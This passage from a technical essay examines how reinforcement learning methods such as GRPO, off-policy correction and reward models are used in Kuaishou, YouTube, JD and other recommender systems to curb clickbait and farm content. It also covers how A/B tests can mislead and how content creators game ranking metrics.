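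The effect of the cut depends on the other videos in the group. If their rewards were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the farm video would still come first after the cut, with an advantage of +1.34. That is defensible, since none of the other sampled videos is better for this user. But if all four videos came from farms, halving every reward would halve both the differences between them and the standard deviation, so the advantages would not change. Subtracting a fixed penalty from each reward would not change them either. The reward therefore has the least effect for users whose samples are full of farm videos, unless engineers add other videos to the group.

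Multiplication also works only because the P-Score is a probability and cannot be negative. If the reward could fall below zero, a factor of 0.5 would raise the farm video's reward from −2 to −1.

In Kuaishou's test, the new reward cut the exposure of farm videos by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. This is good evidence that a reward can shift what a generative recommender shows with little loss of viewing. It is weaker evidence that the problem was solved, because the model had raised farm exposure in the first place. The team does not report the size of that rise, the target share or the value of $\alpha$, so it is unclear whether the cut brought farm videos back to their earlier level.

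Farm videos also differ from clickbait, because a farm can give a copied clip an accurate caption and an original creator can write a misleading one. Engineers could use the same reward against clickbait by making the factor depend on a clickbait score, but the test does not show how well that would work.

### Whether older systems can do this

The OneRec team calls this kind of control "fundamentally unavailable in traditional recommendation systems", but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. Seznam's multiplier and auxiliary loss both cut heavy clickbait sharply in a conventional ranker. Kuaishou's own two-stage actor-critic method had already trained an older recommender on several goals. The mention of filtering also implies that Kuaishou had another way to limit farm videos.

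Wang and colleagues, who also work at Kuaishou, write that traditional retrieval explicitly controls the mix of candidates. Such systems run several retrieval models, for instance one for watch time and one for new videos, and give each a fixed quota. Engineers therefore have to maintain many separate models. The quotas also apply only to the candidates, so a later ranker can still favour the videos they were meant to limit.

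A single generator is probably easier to correct than a system with many stages, because engineers have only one reward to change. In a multi-stage system, a correction at one stage can cause problems at the next, and the OneRec team describes engineers repeatedly patching such problems. The team did not compare its reward with a multiplier or a quota, so the size of the single generator's advantage is unknown.

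### Replacing the learned score with user feedback

Later work at Kuaishou moved away from relying on a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a reward model is open to reward hacking, and instead builds a reward from observed behaviour. The system scores each video by the percentile of the user's watch time among their past watch times for videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter on this measure get an advantage of +1, those with explicit negative feedback, such as a dislike, get −1, and all others get 0, with no comparison to a group average.

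Comparing videos of similar length stops long videos from earning a higher reward just because they take longer to watch. But the reward, like the completion ratio, can still favour a video that keeps people waiting for an ending that never comes. A video that people abandon after three seconds gets 0, the same as an ordinary video, unless they also press "dislike".

Learning from logged videos required another change to the update. The older pipeline selected many of these videos with unknown probabilities. OneRec-V2 therefore sets $\pi_{old}$ equal to the model's current probability, which makes the ratio exactly 1, so a limit on the ratio never takes effect. The gradient for a disliked video can still explode because it contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta$, which is 1,000 for a video with a probability of 0.1%. The new rule, *gradient-bounded policy optimisation*, replaces this factor with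 $1/(1-\pi_\theta)$, which is about 1 for the same video. A disliked video that is already unlikely then causes only a small update.

Neither reward was clearly better in live tests. Compared with the first OneRec, the new model raised time in the app on Kuaishou by 0.269% with the reward model and by 0.299% with user feedback. The first OneRec report treats differences of about 0.1% as significant, so the 0.03-point gap between the two rewards means little. Comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and 0.9% with user feedback, and forwards by 12.0% and 0.8%. According to the team, rewards from user feedback avoid reward hacking. These rewards do avoid errors in a learned score, but clicks are also user feedback, and clickbait exploits them.

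In another test, OneRec-V2 handled every request in the test group, and views of new videos, which neither reward covered, fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. Wang and colleagues later gave OneRec separate decoders for watch time, shares and new videos. Each decoder had a quota of the candidates, a return to the method of Kuaishou's older systems. In a seven-day test on Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, separate decoders did better than a single one, raising the measure for new content by 2.09% and time in the app by 0.37%.

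### HGenPush and behaviour after the click

Push notifications are prone to clickbait because they have to win clicks from people who are not using the app. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *HGenPush* that training on clicks alone misses content quality and user satisfaction, which leads to clickbait recommendations. Their method gives points to each video that a user watches in the session after clicking a notification.

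| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid play, visit to the creator's profile, or time spent in the comments | +2 |
| Like, follow, share or comment | +1 |
| Short play | −2 |
| Dislike | −5 |
| Report | −10 |

Points add up, so a valid play with a like earns 3. The system then standardises them with the GRPO formula, but the group consists of up to 50 videos that the user watched, not samples from the model. The loss is

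$$-\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}w_g\,A_g\,\log\pi_\theta(v_g\mid u)$$

where $\pi_\theta(v_g\mid u)$ is the model's probability of generating video $v_g$. The weight $w_g$ is the cube root of the ratio between the current and old probabilities, because each identifier has three codes. If a video has become twice as likely, its weight is 1.26. The system restricts the weight to a narrow range around 1 and treats it as a constant. An extreme ratio therefore cannot dominate the update, yet every video still contributes, including rare ones with high rewards.

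The points fit the clickbait problem well because a disappointed user tends to leave quickly, but the comparison within the session is less suitable. For example, a notification might earn −2 points because a user clicked it and abandoned its video, yet its advantage would still depend on what the user watches next.

| Rest of the session | Points in the group | Advantage of the abandoned video |
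|---|---|---|
| Three videos the user enjoys | −2, 2, 2, 3 | −1.69 |
| Two enjoyable videos and one the user abandons and reports | −2, 2, 3, −12 | +0.04 |
| Nothing, because the user closes the app | −2 | None |

In the first case, the method works as intended. In the second, the reported video lowers the average so much that the abandoned one scores slightly above it. The third is the classic harm of clickbait, and the formula divides zero by zero. Liang and colleagues do not say how they handle a session with one video, but the usual safeguard, a small constant in the denominator, would make the advantage zero. The method would then not penalize the clickbait, while ordinary training on clicks would still treat it as a success. Comparing the points with the user's average over earlier sessions would fix this.

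Liang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which gives clicked videos more weight in training the longer people watched them. The model's top 100 candidates included the right video at a rate of 0.396 with clicks alone, 0.339 with reweighting and 0.394 with the points. They regard the drop under reweighting as serious damage. But the model's training examples come from clicks on notifications, and if the test examples do too, a system that avoided clickbait should predict them less well. They report no live test of reweighting, which would have settled the matter.

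Adding the points to the click-trained model produced these changes in live use:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Play time from notifications | +0.43% |
| Valid plays | +0.37% |
| Long plays | +0.57% |
| Completed plays | +0.90% |
| Likes | +0.75% |
| Forwards | +7.57% |

All six metrics improved, and more completed plays suggest that fewer people felt misled. But none of the metrics measures clickbait directly, and people can finish or forward a video with a misleading title. Click-through rate did not fall. Compared with Kuaishou's previous notification system, it was 0.998% higher before the points were added and 1.075% higher with them. If the points removed much clickbait, the videos that replaced it were clicked at least as often. The reward's effect is also limited because the generator only supplies candidates, and a conventional ranking model makes the final choice.

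The complete system also recommends videos from creators whom the user seems to trust. It raised daily active users by 0.181%, click-through rate by 1.577% and time in the app by 0.148%. The figures in brackets beside these gains (0.04, 0.11 and 0.75) are probably p-values. If so, only the rise in daily active users is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the gain in time could easily be due to chance.

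### Effects on the rest of the catalogue

Rewards for a few sampled items also change the ranking of items outside the sample. Chen and colleagues measured this on five Amazon shopping datasets by ranking the whole catalogue before and after GRPO training. Their reward depended on matching the item the user chose next. On office products, the quality of the top ten (NDCG@10) improved from 11.59% to 12.55%, but the share of users whose next item appeared in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. This share also fell on the other four datasets, but by much less.

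They traced the drop to negative advantages. The logs contain one next item per user, so GRPO treats every other sampled item as wrong, even when the user would have liked it. It penalizes plausible items this way for many users, which lowers them in the rankings of people who do want them. Removing the negative advantages eliminated the drop, but also the improvement at the top of the rankings. Adding a loss term that preserves the original order of items outside the sample worked better. On office products, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost and kept the improvement at the top.

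This matters for clickbait because many platforms pass a generator's candidates on to other models, where a multiplier can promote an honest video only if the generator has included it.

A learned reward can also narrow what users see. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a language model to recommend beauty products, using scores from a conventional recommender as the reward. Training reduced the number of different products ranked first across 15,750 users from 1,317 to 837, while accuracy barely changed. Much of this narrowing came from the part of the score that is the same for every user. When they trained on each product's average score alone, only 32 products came first. Training with that average subtracted from the reward raised the number to 1,830, with slightly lower accuracy than before training.

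This correction would cancel a clickbait penalty that was already included in the score. A title's clickbait score is the same for every user, so the penalty is part of the item's average, and subtracting the average removes it. Engineers can use both by correcting the learned score first and then applying the penalty.

Raising the reward may not help users. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that GRPO, combined with ordinary training, improved some of the offline reward scores but raised the main engagement measure by only 0.09% in a live test, which was not statistically significant. A version that limited GRPO's updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable raised engagement by 0.43%, which was significant. The two tests ran in different weeks of March, so the comparison is not exact.

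## Learning and testing on live traffic

After choosing a reward, engineers have to train a policy on data that an older policy collected, update the new policy as the feed changes, and find out whether users are better off.

### Learning from an older system's choices

A platform's logs record how users reacted to items that an earlier system chose. If that system showed mostly clickbait, the logs contain little evidence about anything else. In the earlier example with two invented titles, the honest one gets 2.4 seconds of reading per impression and the bait gets 1.6. Suppose the old system showed the bait 80% of the time. A policy-gradient method that doesn't correct for how the data was collected will learn to show each title in proportion to its reward multiplied by its share of the logs, which is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 for the bait and 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48 for the honest title. The new policy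 would show the bait 73% of the time, even though the honest title has the higher reward.

The standard correction multiplies each update by an *importance weight*:

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of recommending item $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ is the old policy's. If the old policy showed an item 1% of the time and the new one would show it 10% of the time, the weight is 10, so each logged impression counts as ten. The weighted average reward over the logs then matches the new policy's average reward, because $\sum_a\beta\,\frac{\pi}{\beta}\,r=\sum_a\pi\,r$. In the example, the corrected method shifts entirely to the honest title.

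In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied this correction to a YouTube model that picks candidates from millions of videos. They first ran a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that showed the best item least often. By their formula, a policy trained without the correction recommends the best item only 4.5% of the time and favours the items worth 5 and 6 points. With the correction, the policy converged on the best item.

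YouTube could not look up $\beta$, because several recommenders had produced the logs and some of them always made the same choice in a given state. The researchers therefore added a second output to the network to predict which item the mixture of these recommenders would choose. They stopped its gradient so that it would not affect the main policy. Errors in this prediction distort the weights. *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* (2023) attributes this weakness to every method that has to estimate an unknown logging policy.

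In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently nominated videos. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but total watch time did not change significantly. The test shows that the correction can weaken the feedback loop that keeps already prominent videos prominent. It did not measure whether the newly promoted videos were less clickbaity.

### Choosing a whole page

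The standard correction looks for the single best item, but a feed shows many at once. Chen and colleagues therefore modelled a page as $K$ independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. An item with probability $\pi$ appears on the page with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Differentiating this with respect to $\pi$ gives an extra factor for each update:

$$\lambda_K=K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

YouTube used $K=16$.

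| Probability on each draw | Chance of appearing on the page | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 0.0005 |

With the top-K correction, training raises a good item's probability quickly while the item is unlikely to appear and almost stops once it is nearly certain to appear, which leaves room for other good items. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation with two good items worth 10 and 9 points. The standard correction gave almost all the probability to the first, while the top-K correction with $K=2$ split it roughly 60 to 40.

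On YouTube, the top-K correction raised watch time by 0.85% compared with the standard correction, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%. In a later test, $K=1$ reduced watch time by 0.66% compared with $K=16$, and $K=2$ reduced it by 0.35%. The method assumes a user interacts with at most one item and that the other items on the page do not affect its value, so it cannot account for the harm a page full of teasing titles does to the whole feed.

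### Why rarely shown items suffer most

Importance weights remove a bias but add noise. In 1,000 logged impressions, an item shown 1% of the time appears about ten times. If 4% of users would click it, there is a 66% chance that none of those ten impressions gets a click, which makes the item look worthless. If one does, the item's estimated click rate is 10%, and the weight of 10 magnifies that error's effect on training. Honest articles that a click-trained feed rarely shows have this problem.

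The problem grows when the reward includes later behaviour, because the exact weight is then the product of the ratios for the current recommendation and every later one. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten ratios of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. YouTube kept only the first ratio, accepting some bias in return for less noise. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, kept up to ten when they trained a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions. They estimated the reward per session at 0.613 without any correction, 0.625 with one ratio and 0.631 with ten, and found no further gain with 15. These are offline estimates without confidence intervals, so the difference between one ratio and ten may not matter in practice.

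Engineers usually limit the noise by *clipping*, which replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. YouTube's cap was $e^3$, about 20. An item whose probability of being recommended rises from 0.1% to 10% should have a weight of 100, but this cap reduces it to about 20. Even so, raising the cap to $e^5$, about 148, reduced watch time by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a looser cap lets the policy overfit to a few logged items that happened to receive high rewards.

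Matveev and colleagues got their best results with weights capped at 0.5, so a recommendation with a weight of 10 counts the same as one with a weight of 1. The correction can still reduce the weight of items that the new policy avoids, but it can't give extra weight to good items that the old system rarely recommended. A cap chosen for stable training can therefore make the correction much less useful against clickbait.

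Another way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward before applying the weight. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a formula for the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient without adding bias.

### Filling the gaps with a critic

An off-policy actor-critic method relies less on importance weights because the actor trains on the critic's estimates for the items it would now choose. The critic can learn from thousands of impressions of similar articles. Wu, Xu and Wang (2023) combined off-policy actor-critic learning with supervised training in *SOAC* and reported better recommendations than earlier methods that mix supervised and reinforcement learning.

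However, critics are least reliable for the same rarely shown items. *Towards Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Policies* (2024) warns that, without live feedback, actor-critic methods and Q-learning assign unrealistic values to choices missing from the data.

A *doubly robust* estimate combines the critic with importance weights. For a single recommendation it is

$$\hat V(s)+w\,\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

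where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for the logged item and $\hat V(s)$ is its average estimate for the new policy's choices. The second term uses the logged reward $r$ to correct the critic's error. Suppose the new policy would show an honest article 10% of the time, and the critic values it at 1.0 when its true value is 2.4. The critic correctly values everything else at 1.6. Its average is then 1.54, although the true average is 1.68. If the old policy showed the article 1% of the time, the correction adds 0.01 × 10 × 1.4 = 0.14 on average and removes the error. With a cap of 5 on the weight, it would remove only half of it.

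### Exploration and its cost

No correction can recover information about items that the old system never showed, so a feed has to *explore*, which means sometimes showing items that do not currently look best. Showing completely random videos would be too risky for YouTube because some would be inappropriate, so Chen and colleagues filled part of the page with the most probable items and drew the rest at random from a larger set of likely candidates.

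They tested separately whether exploration reduced watch time and whether training on the resulting data increased it. Serving the partly random page without changing the training had no significant effect on watch time. They then divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups saw predictable recommendations, and the third saw partly random ones. One model trained on data from the first and second groups, and the other on data from the first and third. Both models had the same amount of data, but the one with exploratory data increased watch time by 0.07%. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it came from exploring with only 5% of users.

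Exploration is practical for a feed of Seznam's size. Each of the two invented titles needed about 1,050 impressions before the difference in reading time became clear. Giving that many to each of Seznam's 2,000 new items a day would take 2.1 million impressions, a little more than one for each of its 1.8 million daily users. A video platform with millions of uploads a day could not test every item so thoroughly. It could use fewer impressions by not exploring titles with very high clickbait scores, but it would never find out which of those scores were wrong.

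### Late and scarce feedback

The most useful evidence against clickbait often arrives late. In the advertising system at Meta described earlier, a user counts as lost after 15 days without a visit. Xu and colleagues retrained the model every 12 hours, so it went through about 30 rounds of training before it could use the fact that a user had left. By then a news article is out of date. The system can still benefit if what it learns applies to the article's publisher or style, but not if it applies only to that article.

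Shorter waits lose some of this evidence. YouTube's model received new data within 24 hours and counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. That reward window can show that someone stopped watching after a disappointing video, but not that they stayed away for a week.

Strong signals of satisfaction are also rare. In Matveev and colleagues' music data, users liked only 1.13% of tracks. The researchers gave a reward of 1 for each like and 0.1 for a full listen, with partial listens rewarded in proportion. If users hear more than 11.3% of each track on average, listening contributes more to the total reward than likes do. A reward that appears to emphasise satisfaction can therefore consist mainly of time spent, so engineers should check how much each part contributes in total.

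### Changing catalogues and reference models

News feeds and shops add items constantly, so old data lose value, although more data can still help with rare events. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* describes a recommender at JD trained on one week of interactions. Extending the period to several months consistently made its predictions worse, probably because users' interests and the available products had changed.

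This causes a problem for the KL penalty, which keeps the new policy close to a reference model. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty that kept YouTube's policy close to its earlier versions, and it brought no improvement beyond what clipping gave. They argue that a changing catalogue requires large policy changes. Seznam's ranker trains every five minutes, so a copy frozen for one day is 288 updates behind.

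Refreshing the copy solves that problem but strengthens the reward. As shown earlier, the best policy under the usual KL penalty multiplies each old probability $p(a)$ by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. If engineers then make the new policy the reference and train again, the factor applies a second time. After $n$ rounds the result is

$$q_n(a)\;\propto\;p(a)\,e^{n\,r(a)/\beta}$$

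Two rounds therefore have the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example with three articles, the most clickbaity article fell from 50% of recommendations to 20% after one round, and would fall to 6% after two. If engineers refresh the reference every day and keep the same penalty weight, the correction gets stronger every day.

Ordinary training on fresh data can replace a reference model, as it does in OneRec and JD's *GenRec*. This is a fairly safe anchor for a model that predicts clicks, because a title's click rate does not depend much on how often the feed shows it. A generative recommender, however, learns which items appear in the logs, and these depend on the policy that chose them. Once the retrained policy serves most users, its own choices fill the logs, and training on them no longer keeps it close to the original policy. Engineers could prevent this by keeping a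 small group of users on a version without the new reward and training the reference on their data, but those users would continue to see more clickbait.

### The cost of generating samples

GRPO also needs computing power to generate and score its samples. OneRec generates 512 items for each of 1% of users, an average of about five per user in the training data. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, training runs on 90 servers with eight GPUs each, and a separate service generates the samples. The service receives updated model parameters every 1,000 training steps.

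Increasing the group size helped up to 512 samples, but quadrupling it to 2,048 brought no extra benefit. In tests with a reward for predicted viewing, OneRec increased time in the app by 1.49% with groups of 128, 1.82% with 512 and 1.78% with 2,048, compared with Kuaishou's older system.

### Offline scores and live results

Before a live test, engineers can use the logs to estimate how well a new policy would do, but these estimates can be far off. Matveev and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.59 per session in their test data. For a model trained only to imitate the old recommendations, weighting the logged rewards gave an estimate of 1.31, more than twice that average. They attribute the error to clipped weights and mistakes in their estimate of the old policy. The doubly robust estimate for the same model was a much more plausible 0.60. By the doubly robust estimate, reinforcement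 learning was 2% better than supervised training on tracks that users had liked or finished.

A reward model's score is an even weaker test when the policy was trained to raise it. The OneRec team compared training on samples from an earlier pre-trained model with training on samples from the current policy (*on-policy* sampling). The team calls the model that generates samples the "reference model", a name unrelated to any KL penalty. On-policy sampling raised the predicted probability of viewing by 5.61%, but time in the app by only 0.04%.

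The team attributes the gap to slight reward hacking caused by a poorly defined reward. The reward had some value, because watch time rose by 0.79%. But the 0.04% change in how long people stayed is below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant, so there is no good evidence that on-policy sampling made them stay longer.

In other tests of the viewing reward, the way the system used the score mattered. The table compares OneRec with Kuaishou's older system, before and after reinforcement learning.

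| Candidates generated per request | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | Time in the app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

With 32 candidates, reinforcement learning more than doubled the drop in videos viewed. With 128, most of the drop occurred without it. With 512, reinforcement learning made the drop smaller and slightly reduced watch time. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot be the main cause of the drop in every case. The drop without it grew with the number of candidates, as one would expect if the system used the viewing score to pick among them. If so, a flawed reward changed what people saw even before any policy trained on it.

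Views could have fallen because people watched longer videos that they liked, or because videos kept them waiting for a disappointing ending. Watch time cannot distinguish the two. When the team switched to the P-Score, which combines several responses, reinforcement learning raised watch time by 0.21% and videos viewed by 0.17% on Kuaishou. These gains are much smaller, but both measures moved in the same direction.

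### When to trust the reward model

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* examines why a higher score may not help. Its reward model is a ranker that JD trained on logged clicks and purchases, so it had little training data on products that the shop rarely showed. The researchers generated 50 candidates for each user and compared how the generator and the reward model ranked the product that the user chose next. Its average position was 15.8 in the generator's ranking and 15.3 in the reward model's. With 128 candidates, the reward model's ranking was slightly worse than the generator's.

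GRPO can turn such a weak signal into strong updates because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299 produce advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. When all the candidates are about equally good, the model therefore learns mainly from random errors in the scores.

The researchers' method, *AdaGRPO*, keeps ordinary supervised training for every example and adds the GRPO loss only if the example passes two tests:

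1. The generator does not already rank the chosen product in the top third of its candidates.
2. The reward model ranks the chosen product in its top third, and ranks five products generated for other users in its bottom tenth.

On examples that passed the first test, the reward model moved the chosen product up 11.4 places out of 50. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the test selects cases that the generator ranked badly, and a random order would have moved the product up about 5 places. The reward model was still clearly better than chance, which supports using it selectively.

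The table shows the results at the end of training. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the top ten contained the product the user chose.

| Training | Hit rate | Invalid identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Supervised and GRPO on every example | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 0.27% |

GRPO on its own raised the reward model's scores but made the recommendations less accurate. Live tests compared each method with the production system of the time. Applying GRPO to every example had no significant effect on click-through rate or the time users spent on items. AdaGRPO raised click-through rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, both significant. The AdaGRPO test lasted only eight days.

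*GenRec* reports a longer test, run for a month on JD's home page with 10% of traffic for each version. Compared with the existing system, the generative model raised clicks by 8.5% without reinforcement learning and by 9.5% with it. Completed purchases rose by 7.3% and 8.7%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from the new generator, while reinforcement learning added about 0.9% to clicks and 1.3% to purchases. Both versions were significantly better than the existing system, but the paper does not report whether they differed significantly from each other.

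GenRec limits reward hacking with a *relevance gate*, which sets an item's reward to zero if its relevance score is too low. Without the gate, reinforcement learning raised the average reward of the top item from 0.103 to 0.107, but the hit rate for the top 50 fell from 71.9% to 70.2%. With the gate, the reward rose to 0.121 and the hit rate to 74.4%. A news feed could use a similar gate that sets an article's reward to zero if its content does not match its title.

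The table compares the change in reward scores with the live results.

| Change tested | Offline reward | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec: on-policy sampling | +5.6% | Time in the app +0.04% |
| JD: GRPO on every example | +20.7% | Item page views +0.09%, not significant |
| GenRec: reinforcement learning with the gate | +18.0% | Clicks about +0.9% |

The rewards use different scales, and JD's live test used a different baseline from its offline test, so the rows are not directly comparable. But an offline gain of around 20% came with a useful live improvement in one case and no clear improvement in another, so an engineer cannot decide which version to launch from the offline score alone. None of these tests measured clickbait, though a misleading title is less likely to lead to a purchase than to a click.

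### What A/B tests miss

A/B tests are the best available evidence, but most are too short to detect slow harm. OneRec's main test lasted one week. If a new feed drove away an extra 0.1% of its users every week, the loss would be hard to distinguish from chance after one week but would reach about 5% after a year. Meta ran its test for six weeks, long enough for many of the effects in its 15-day window to appear. A platform can keep a small group on the old system for several months after a launch, though it then has to maintain both.

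The groups in a test also share training data. When YouTube tested its off-policy correction, both models trained on the full traffic, and almost all of that data came from the control model's recommendations. After a full launch, the new model would learn mostly from its own recommendations and might behave differently. For example, during a test, a model that avoids clickbait still learns how clickbait performs from the control group's data. After the launch it gets less of that data and may become worse at predicting how new kinds of clickbait will perform. YouTube's exploration test partly avoided this problem by training each model on data from its own 5% of users, although both still shared data from the other 90%.

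YouTube adopted each improvement before testing the next, so every test had a different control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the gains from successive tests therefore can't be added together.

Randomly assigning users also doesn't separate the creators, because the same people write for both groups. Seznam's multiplier cut impressions of heavy clickbait by 77.9% among the users who received it. If those users made up 5% of the audience, a publisher of heavy clickbait would lose only about 4% of its impressions, too little to make it change its titles. After a full launch, it would lose almost four-fifths. If some publishers did change their titles during the test, both groups would see the new titles, and the comparison would miss the improvement. A platform could instead introduce the change in some regions or languages first, so that most creators would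 be in the same group as their readers. But with far fewer groups to compare, only large effects would be clear.

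## How content creators respond

A platform chooses its reward by studying existing items. Once the feed ranks by that reward, creators who depend on the feed for views or income have a reason to make items that score well. The same reward can then become a worse guide to quality.

Suppose a platform promotes new videos whose first three seconds hold a trial audience. Of 1,000 new videos, 100 are good. If 80 of the good ones and 90 of the 900 poor ones pass the trial, 47% of the promoted videos are good. If the makers of poor videos learn to write better openings and half of their videos pass, that share drops to 15%. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a similar problem with trial audiences, using a toy model in which the amount of new content triples and all the additional videos just pass the trial. Only about 7% of the content in the top pool is then good.

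Creators act on what they believe about an algorithm. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which some creators thought algorithms favour provocative content and changed what they made, sometimes to clickbait. Others asked for replies because they believed comments increase reach. If a platform demotes clickbait without announcing it, creators may therefore change few of their titles until they notice.

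### A game of quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality $q$ and its level of gaming tricks $b$, such as a sensational title. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks. In the paper's main example, the three quantities are

$$\text{engagement}=q+b,\qquad \text{user's benefit}=u_0+q-\frac{b}{t},\qquad \text{creator's cost}=q+kb$$

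Here $u_0$ is the benefit of an item made with no effort, $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, and $k$, which is at least 0 and below 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The platform considers only items that would give the user a benefit of zero or more, and shows the one with the highest engagement. The creator of that item earns 1, and all creators incur their costs whether or not their item is shown.

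The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose there are two creators, tricks cost nothing ($k=0$), and $u_0=t=1$. A user accepts an item as long as $b$ is at most $1+q$, so each creator uses tricks up to that limit. Neither can settle on a fixed quality, because the other would choose a slightly higher one and win. Instead, each picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An item of quality $q$ then wins with probability $q$ and costs $q$, so every choice earns zero on average and neither creator has a reason to change.

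Quality and clickbait tricks rise together because users put up with more tricks in a better item, so a creator who invests in quality can also use more of them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in every equilibrium if all users have the same tolerance and tricks require some investment. If users differ in tolerance, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of user but not necessarily across the whole catalogue.

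The table applies their equilibrium formulas to the example. The third row lies outside their model, which assumes that tricks are always the easier way to raise engagement.

| Platform ranks by | Cost of tricks $k$ | Average quality consumed | Average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | Above 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
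| Nothing (random choice) | Any | 0 | 1 |

Raising the cost of tricks from 0 to 0.5 lowers average quality from 0.67 to 0.14. Creators will spend at most 1 to win, so money spent on tricks leaves less for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality keeps falling as this cost rises towards 1. They suggest that platforms publish their ranking metrics so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them.

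The last column weakens that advice. When tricks are free, users gain nothing, because creators use the extra quality to get users to tolerate more tricks. At a cost of 0.5, users are slightly better off despite the lower quality. If a penalty made engagement cost more to gain through tricks than through quality, creators in this example would abandon tricks and compete on quality alone, so a severe penalty would not lower quality as a mild one could.

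In the first two rows, users get a benefit of 1 from random choice and at most 0.08 from engagement ranking, even though random choice gives creators no reason to make any effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is better for users whenever all users have the same tolerance and effortless content has some value ($u_0>0$). If effortless content has no value, users get zero benefit either way. In a related example about watch time, with two kinds of user, either method can be better.

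Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. When users differ widely in their tolerance for clickbait, each creator targets one group and can win only a small part of the audience, so creators have little reason to improve quality. In one example with $N$ groups, where tricks take no effort, average quality is at most $1/N$, compared with two-thirds when the platform ranks by quality. With enough groups, ranking by quality also brings more engagement, but it does not when all users have the same tolerance.

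A platform that cannot rank content precisely by quality might still set a minimum quality for showing it. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a feed that matches viewers to their preferred topics regardless of quality. Creators then have no incentive to make an effort, and quality collapses. Setting a minimum restores the incentive.

The weakest part of *Clickbait vs. Quality*, when applied to clickbait, is the assumption that users know an item's benefit before they choose it, so no user in the model opens an article and feels cheated. Immorlica and colleagues offer another reading for clickbait titles, in which users whose benefit falls below zero leave the platform. But the platform would then need to know in advance which items would drive each user away.

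### The check on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by readers' ratings of how angry each tweet's author seemed, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favourites. The table gives the rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

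| Tweets | Personalised feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

The correlations are weak, though all but the last are statistically significant. The bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. If readers simply reward anger with favourites, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones, so the data fit the theorem but don't test its explanation.

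Clickbait tricks may raise some measures of engagement but not others. *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026) reports an experiment in which 203 adults rated mock social media posts. They said they were less likely to like, comment on or share posts in a clickbait style, and the style damaged the credibility of accurate posts more than that of false ones. These are stated intentions, and the experiment did not measure clicks, which clickbait titles often attract. Still, a creator who needs shares may have less reason to write clickbait than one who needs clicks.

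### When creators set their own click rates

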